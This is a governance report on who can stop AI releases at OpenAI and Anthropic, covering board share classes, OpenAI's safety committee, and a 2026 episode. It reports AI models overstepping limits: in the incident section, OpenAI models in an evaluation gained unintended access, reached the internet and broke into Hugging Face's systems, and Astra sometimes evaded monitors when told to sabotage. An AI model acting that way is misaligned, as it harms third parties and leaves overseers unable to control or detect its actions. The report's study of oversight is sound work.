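### What the Foundation's shares control

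The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. While the Foundation holds that stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, create most kinds of new stock that could vote for directors, or amend the charter in a way that specifically harms Class N. Ben and Jerry's independent directors had no such right over asset sales or changes to the rules on who could serve.

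Other shareholders can also remove a director, by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the change. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If the vote is counted over all the ordinary shares and the Foundation opposes a removal, the others need two-thirds of the total from the 74% that they hold:

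0.667 / 0.74 = 0.90.

Holders of about nine in ten of the shares outside the Foundation would have to support removing a director, so a removal could not succeed without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they found too cautious but could not install their own candidate.

The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore doesn't have to argue that the delay will eventually pay for itself, as a board following the Craigslist ruling did.

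The rule excludes profit as a reason but does not require caution. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, says the leading AI companies all claim some version of that aim. Directors could sincerely believe that an early release serves the mission, for example because people would get better medical advice or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it.

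OpenAI's charter of principles also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The attorneys general required the company to adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise does not appear in the company's legal charter, the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

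### How the committee can stop a release

After the Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model, Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Up to this point, management alone makes the decision.

The SSC can then require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Management cannot overturn a halt by showing that it followed the *Preparedness Framework*, or weaken the committee's power by raising the thresholds.

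The committee's discretion matters most when a model is more dangerous than the framework provides for. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but the version in force dated from April 2025 and did not set out the safeguards such a model would need. Somebody therefore had to judge, without a written standard, whether the new safeguards were good enough.

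The committee can intervene in time only if it knows what the company is doing. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and the board's committees, without a vote, and receives the directors' regular materials plus anything else they are given on safety and security. This addresses part of the problem in 2023, when directors depended on Altman for their information. But if research staff don't pass a warning on to the board, the chair may not hear of it either.

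**What the public documents leave open.** The memorandum says that a contract between the company and the Foundation will give the SSC an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract. It has also not said how it interprets "safety and security", and it has not released the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Several practical questions depend on these texts:

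- The committee may have to approve every release, or it may only have the right to object. In the first case a model waits until the committee acts, and in the second it goes out unless the committee acts. A TechCrunch story that Sizov (2026) republished in Ukrainian says that the SSC has the final say on releases, while Stokel-Walker describes a power to intervene.
- The memorandum names halting a release, but not halting a training run or internal use. The committee does oversee "model development", and a power to require safeguards could extend to a pause in training. A company lawyer could also argue that it doesn't.
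- A halt clearly covers a model that customers have not yet received. Whether the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw one they already use is less certain.
- Some commercial decisions affect safety, such as a contract with the military or an agreement to give a partner access to a model. OpenAI has not said whether the committee must approve them.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to disclose so little.

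### What the committee has done

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases, he said, models were delayed while the committee waited for information or data it had requested before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's first months under the agreements.

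Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a policy document because he was under oath and described what the committee had done. His reference to a final review also suggests that the SSC routinely reviews models before release. At Meta and xAI, by contrast, no published rule gives a committee outside management the power to delay a model.

Even so, Kolter's testimony covers only delays, which are an easier use of the power because a company can wait a few days or weeks without much harm. The quoted passages do not include the models' names, the length of the delays, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. An order to abandon a finished flagship model would be a much harder test of the committee's power, and the staff and business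 partners who defeated the 2023 board would still have the means to resist.

### Who could overrule the committee

Neither Altman nor the company's investors can formally overrule the SSC. Kolter holds no seat on the company's board, so shareholders cannot vote to remove him. The committee's main vulnerability is the Foundation's board, of which it is a part.

By October 2026 that board had eleven members, and nine of them, including Altman, were also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners critical of OpenAI. As Foundation directors, they appoint the company's board, where they hold most of the seats. They could presumably also change who sits on the SSC. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, but it does not protect any particular chair from replacement. The Foundation must notify the California attorney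 general before making a material change to the committee's authority. Eliminating the committee's power to halt releases would probably break the agreement, since OpenAI promised that the committee would keep that power.

The nine directors owe different duties in their two roles and must take annual training on the difference. On the same day, a director might plan how to raise the company's value and then decide, without considering that value, whether to support a committee that wants to hold back its best product. Aprill said of the arrangement that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

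Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, the one director who kept his seat through the 2023 crisis, has a stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, as does Altman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that use OpenAI's products. Each of these directors has a reason besides the mission to want OpenAI to grow, though none of this shows that any of them put money ahead of safety.

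The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delaying releases. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost it about $20 billion on paper. The warrant strengthens this incentive. A tenfold rise from the $500 billion valuation implied by the October 2025 figures would make the company worth $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Fried and Reiter, who prefer guardians that need their companies to earn money, might think the arrangement reassures investors, but that dependence is a drawback for a body that may have to stop a profitable system.

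### Part-time members and missing staff

The committee has become more independent of management since its early days. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Taylor, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Altman among its members. The next month OpenAI reorganised the committee, with Kolter as chair and without Altman.

The committee's members are still part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. Its recruitment page, *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, refers to "much of the organization still left to build". At the Musk trial Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company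 was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The Foundation could fix this. The company must give it the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. The Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable programmes within a year, and a dozen full-time analysts for the SSC would cost a tiny fraction of that. The analysts could read test results and question engineers directly, so the committee would not have to rely on management's summary.

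### Paul Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano and put him on the SSC. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop the now standard method of training language models on human feedback. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became an adviser to the US government's centre for AI testing. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his government work from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

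On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

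*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, since it came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. In a reply to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the version of his statement on the forum LessWrong, a writer who had also been affiliated with OpenAI argues that such ties have led safety researchers, including Christiano, to compromise their integrity.

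Whatever OpenAI's motive, the committee gained a member who can assess technical evidence himself and had publicly criticised the company before joining. If he were overruled on an important release, his resignation would attract attention, which gives him some influence beyond his vote. But he is one of eleven directors, and all the others except Kolter still sit on both boards.

### The critics' review and OpenAI's answers

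Not For Private Gain's review, published shortly before Christiano's appointment, assesses the agreements point by point. Its writers campaigned against the restructuring, but they credit OpenAI where they find compliance. The table gives their verdicts on the terms that matter most for stopping a model.

| Commitment | Critics' verdict | OpenAI's position or later events |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | Foundation still holds the Class N stock |
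| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| SSC has an approval right by contract | Presumed compliant | Contract unpublished |
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its inquiry into the summer incident |
| Company gives the Foundation the resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | Foundation is recruiting |
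| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only employee on the board |
| Second director serves only the Foundation | To be determined | Christiano appointed on 9 September |
| Company reports publicly on its mission each year | To be determined | No report by September |

The fourth verdict is the most serious and the hardest to prove. The critics infer from the summer's security failures that the company may not have put the mission first. But the charter's rule concerns what directors consider, and a company can make a bad safety decision through carelessness or poor information without weighing profits. Proving a breach would require records of how the company made its decisions, which the attorneys general could request but the public can't.

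How many directors are independent depends on the definition. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his or her judgment. On a narrow reading, only Altman is not independent. Critics also exclude customers and business partners, so they doubt that most of the directors qualify.

OpenAI has responded to doubts about its safety work by bringing in more outside expertise. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could give the SSC evidence that does not come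 from management, but they would not settle the critics' complaints about overlapping boards or the unpublished contract.

OpenAI could answer several of those complaints in the annual report on its mission. The critics asked it to disclose when and why the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and how the company had informed the committee of security incidents. OpenAI does not appear to have published a first report by early December 2026, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum's wording is "at least annually", with no date, so the company may argue that it still has time. Its competitor Anthropic has already issued a *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which closes with a commentary from the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

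### What a stock market listing could change

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for an IPO, though it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). At the time, investors valued the company at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

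Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors would dilute its 26% stake, but its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock and does not depend on the size of that stake. OpenAI would presumably count as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, but the memorandum would still require a mostly independent board.

Dilution would make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the Foundation's share of the votes fell to 20%, they would need about 83% of the remaining votes instead of 90%. They would still have to win that majority from thousands of scattered holders, and the Foundation would still fill the vacancy.

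A bigger change would need the Foundation's consent. Before a listing, banks or large investors might ask it to give up some Class N rights, perhaps by letting shareholders elect a few directors. Nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the company going public. The Foundation would have to give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any material reduction in those rights. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal, but the memorandum gives him no explicit veto. If he objected, he would probably have to argue in court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the charity, or that OpenAI was breaking the agreement.

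The SSC's approval right is less certain, because it depends on the unpublished contract. A listing would not normally cancel an agreement between a company and its parent, but this contract could include a clause that ends it on a listing, or the two sides could amend it beforehand. They would have to send any material amendment promptly to the attorney general but would not have to publish it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the contract and the Class N powers will survive a listing. The answer may appear first in a prospectus, because American securities law generally requires a company going public to disclose its material contracts and the rights attached to each class of stock.

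## OpenAI in summer 2026: who slowed training and who restarted it

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills internally, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Over about the next six weeks, it paused some of its training, tightened its controls, restarted its largest training run and released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability.

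OpenAI's pause in summer 2026 is the best-documented recent pause at a leading AI developer, mainly because OpenAI described it in a series of posts. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published with it on 26 August. OpenAI usually gives the date of a decision and some reason for it, but doesn't name the person who made it.

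| Date | Decision | Who made it | Rule or reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | On-call staff advised it | None |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations | Not public | Repairs were in place |
| From 19 July | Stop the evaluation, then pause some training for two weeks | Not public | The break-in |
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Not public | Possible "Critical" capability under the *Preparedness Framework* |
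| By 18 August | Keep the largest training run on hold | Not public | Need for more evidence of safe behaviour |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Not public | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rate Astra "Critical" | Not public | Further tests |
| 3 September | Release Astra | Not public | Safeguards reduced the risk enough |

### The chances to stop earlier

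OpenAI got its first warning in late May, when an internal team noticed a model exchanging unauthorised messages and models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was "not required", according to the technical report.

On 5 July, after the models' activity crashed an internal service, responders found that the models had gained far more access than OpenAI intended. The company took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of the response understood how the models were communicating. On 8 July the models found another way onto the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

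Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that an executive or investor pressed the staff to keep going. The staff could also have stopped the evaluation with little disruption, since no customer depended on it. The staff on call seem to have misjudged the danger. The board never heard about the mistake, so a more independent board would not have corrected it either.

Restarting the evaluations on 7 July probably mattered more than the decision in June, because OpenAI resumed them before it understood what the models had been doing. If it had stopped them on 27 June and resumed just as quickly, the result might well have been the same.

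OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how far it was at fault. In its blog post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote "could have". OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight.

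### How OpenAI slowed down

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs. The next day it connected the activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the wider slowdown. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

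OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because the company then took extra time over safety.

OpenAI's explanations of its motive did not quite match. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". At a briefing that day, its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that all of its measures were meant "to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Both statements may be fair, because OpenAI was also responding to worrying test results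 from Astra, which had no part in the break-in. OpenAI tied only the Astra results to a written rule, citing the *Preparedness Framework* when it restricted work on that model. It cited no written rule for the two-week pause.

OpenAI also changed what its staff must do when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the responders needed a reason to stop. This gives fairly junior staff limited authority to stop an activity without first persuading an executive.

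By November OpenAI could carry out such orders faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

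### Did OpenAI follow its own rule for "Critical" models?

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

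Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model qualifies for the rating if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The prescribed response is stricter than what OpenAI did in August. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. The version in force had no such standard because OpenAI had not made the promised update.

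Not For Private Gain, the campaign that reviewed OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have had. A possible defence is that on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the rating for Astra. It spent the next weeks specifying isolation, encryption and monitoring requirements, and gave Astra the rating on 1 September, when it judged those safeguards good enough. The framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to publish the standard before it resumes work.

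That defence may satisfy the wording, but it defeats much of the purpose of writing a standard in advance, which is to let others check whether a company has met it. If the company writes the requirements while a finished model is waiting, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose them because they were sufficient or because it could meet them quickly.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after the disclosure, reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI had reached the threshold even earlier, because the break-in itself showed "Critical" capability. Their argument depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only "High". If it had rated the other, a research prototype, "Critical" in July, the rule on halting development would have applied to that model before OpenAI announced anything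 about Astra.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Most of it dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain points out that the existing version predates the restructuring and does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

The campaigners also note that the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaching, does not include the duty to halt development. OpenAI says this document and the *Preparedness Framework* complement each other, and that the latter may go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's firmest promise to stop is therefore in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it can change more freely.

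### The restart and the release

On 18 August OpenAI said that before going ahead with its largest run it would do smaller-scale training and tests, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI wrote that it was working on clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

OpenAI restarted the run two days later. It announced this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The post includes test results for Astra itself, but not the evidence that justified the restart, the result OpenAI had required, or the name of whoever approved the restart. It is also unclear whether the clearer rules were ready by then.

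OpenAI did not say when the hold began. If it began when the company disclosed the break-in, it delayed the run by about five and a half weeks. The hold ended ten days after the public learned of it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it "Critical". At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

The test results gave OpenAI a reasonable case for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

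But OpenAI chose and ran those tests. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the discussion of their limits in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It acknowledged there that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But the 30-minute rule takes effect only after a monitor raises an alert, so if a model can avoid triggering one, staff will not know that they have something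 to stop.

### What the SSC, the board and investors did

The only clear role in the public record for the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that can halt releases, is overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. On 24 July a company spokesperson said the review was proceeding "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's announcements about the pause, the restart and the release do not mention the committee, either of OpenAI's boards, or investors.

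The SSC probably reviewed Astra before release, since its chair testified in May that the committee held final reviews of models. But the two formal delays he described happened before the summer, so they are not evidence that the committee slowed Astra.

The *Preparedness Framework* gives Sam Altman or his delegate the final decision, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot delay it by withholding its advice. Altman or a delegate presumably approved Astra's release, and perhaps the restart as well. The board could have reversed a decision, but OpenAI has not reported that it did.

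The SSC also had little chance to prevent the break-in. Its best-established power is over releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation. If the leaders handling the July response did not understand what the models were doing, the SSC's part-time directors are unlikely to have known more. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings.

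Investors had an interest in the outcome because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI's handling of the controversy could directly affect the initial share price. A visible pause might reassure buyers that the company was under control, but a long delay to its best model would reduce revenue just before the sale. No public evidence shows that investors asked OpenAI to pause or to avoid a long delay.

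### Departures and a disputed reorganisation

OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the break-in, according to Not For Private Gain. The same review quotes an unnamed employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

In August the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said these research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

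The arrangement might work well, since specialists can be closer to the models they assess, but it could mean that fewer people look at all the dangers together. According to the Financial Times' dates, the change came only about a week before OpenAI concluded that Astra might have crossed its highest threshold.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI justified its releases, but it concerned the culture in general and doesn't establish that any particular decision that summer was wrong.

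### A working stop or the company's own terms?

OpenAI's claim that it slows down when needed has some support. It delayed its most important model and its largest training run, spent computing power on monitoring, and moved staff to security and safety work. No government is known to have ordered these steps. Staff carried out the pause with no sign of a revolt like the one that defeated the board in November 2023. They had less reason to resist this time because the order came from their own management, they had seen the harm, and nobody was proposing to give up the model for good.

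The critics are right that OpenAI acted late. It extended its strongest monitoring only after its models had attacked another company, and began revising its rules only when Astra was close to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures do not excuse OpenAI's missed warnings, but they suggest that commercial developers in general had not prepared for what their models could do.

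OpenAI also controlled nearly every term of the pause. It decided which work to stop, what would justify a restart, whether it had enough evidence, and how much to tell the public. The SSC may have influenced some of these choices privately, but there is no record of anyone outside management insisting on a longer pause, or of management having to wait when it wanted to proceed.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's management can stop large parts of its own research for several weeks, but weak evidence that anyone else could make it do so. OpenAI could strengthen the case by publishing who approved the restart on 28 August, which tests that person relied on, and whether the SSC saw the results beforehand. If the committee could have refused and agreed to the restart based on the evidence, the decision would look much more like an independently supervised one. If it learned about the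 restart afterwards, management was supervising itself when the commercial pressure to resume was probably greatest.

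## Anthropic: a trust, a founder share and an employee vote

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic keeps its overseers and directors further apart. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, choose four of its seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees cannot ordinarily halt a release themselves. They have to work through the directors, who supervise the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company's founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trustees.

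Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company went public, sets out these arrangements. Stokel-Walker described the same division of power on 19 November, the day trading began. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026), but gained almost no influence over who runs the company.

### Five classes of shares

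| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
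| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Class T stock does not vote in it, so the trust's power cannot be added to the founders' 50.1%.

Class N stock turns into Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon or Google sold, the number of voting shares would rise, but Class A holders would still split 49.9%. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes.

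That 5% implies a total of about 17 billion shares before the offering. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. That comes to 1.4% of the company each and 10% together. An earlier report, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Their combined stake would then be about 0.2% of the company. With ordinary dual-class stock, founders with a stake that small would need about 500 votes per share to keep a majority.

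For now, their own Class A shares add at least about five percentage points to the 50.1%. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who can replace the directors

The founders hold Class F through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and the chair of its board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, but *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

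Any four of the seven members can direct the share, so no individual founder has the control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta or Elon Musk has at SpaceX. Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him, and four of the others could vote him and his sister off the board.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public's choice wins. The table shows who fills the seven seats in different situations. The last row reflects an extra condition on one of the trust's seats.

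| Situation | Trust decides | Founders decide | Class A holders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of founders agrees | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Founders are deadlocked | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Founder share has lapsed | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust's fourth choice is not approved | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Only the trust can normally replace a majority of the board on its own. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could do it. The founders can replace three directors but need the trust's cooperation to replace more.

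A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the 50.1%. Three are enough when five members remain, and two when three remain. The share lapses if membership stays below three for 90 days. A Reuters story on a draft of the filing, republished in Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), reports that successors count towards this minimum, so the share could outlast the founders.

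After the share lapses, public shareholders will elect three directors, but not all at once, because Anthropic's board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story. The trust will still choose the majority, since Class T has no expiry date. The trust will probably be stronger than it is now, because the founders will no longer have a block of votes to oppose it.

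### The fourth seat and the employee vote

Anthropic's charter attaches additional approval requirements to one of the trust's four seats (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E stock carries a vote only on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). These descriptions are consistent if employees and founders both have a say over that seat, though the employee vote may also cover other changes to the trust.

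The fourth seat matters because dismissing a chief executive or forbidding a release takes four of seven votes. If the trust fills only three seats, its directors need the vote of a director the founders elected. OpenAI's independent directors held half the seats in November 2023 and likewise could not act without Ilya Sutskever.

An empty board seat can also give management the deciding vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), examines the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, before the IPO. Under it, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could not have used this to save his own job, but he could have used it to settle a dispute over a model. If the rule survived the IPO, he could let a release go ahead when the board was split three to three.

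In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The six remaining directors were three appointed by the trust, the two Amodeis and one elected by investors. During those months, the trust had the right to a majority but did not use it.

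Giving employees a vote is a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI, where staff had no formal say and got their way by threatening to leave. A vote lets them resist a decision without wrecking the company, but they could use it to block cautious trustees as well as reckless ones, so it is unclear whether it makes a stop more likely. Many of Anthropic's employees own stock and would lose money in a long pause, and people who have spent a year building a model may want to see it released. But they also understand the technology better than most trustees do, and some joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety.

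Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. This stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it would do little to prevent a walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened, because the stock pays nothing and employees who left would lose only a vote at their former company.

### Can shareholders still override the trust?

Anthropic's original design let a large majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped create the trust defended this rule as protection for stockholders against the trustees' mistakes. They designed the required majority to grow over time because they thought the company's commitment should become harder to undo as its technology became more powerful. They also called the trust "a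 kind of modest experiment".

The lawyers' article did not settle how large the majority had to be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical review of the company's older charter, objected that nobody could judge the clause without knowing the thresholds and who held the voting shares. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold under one option in that charter at 85% of the voting power from November 2025. The Financial Times also reported an 85% shareholder vote before the IPO.

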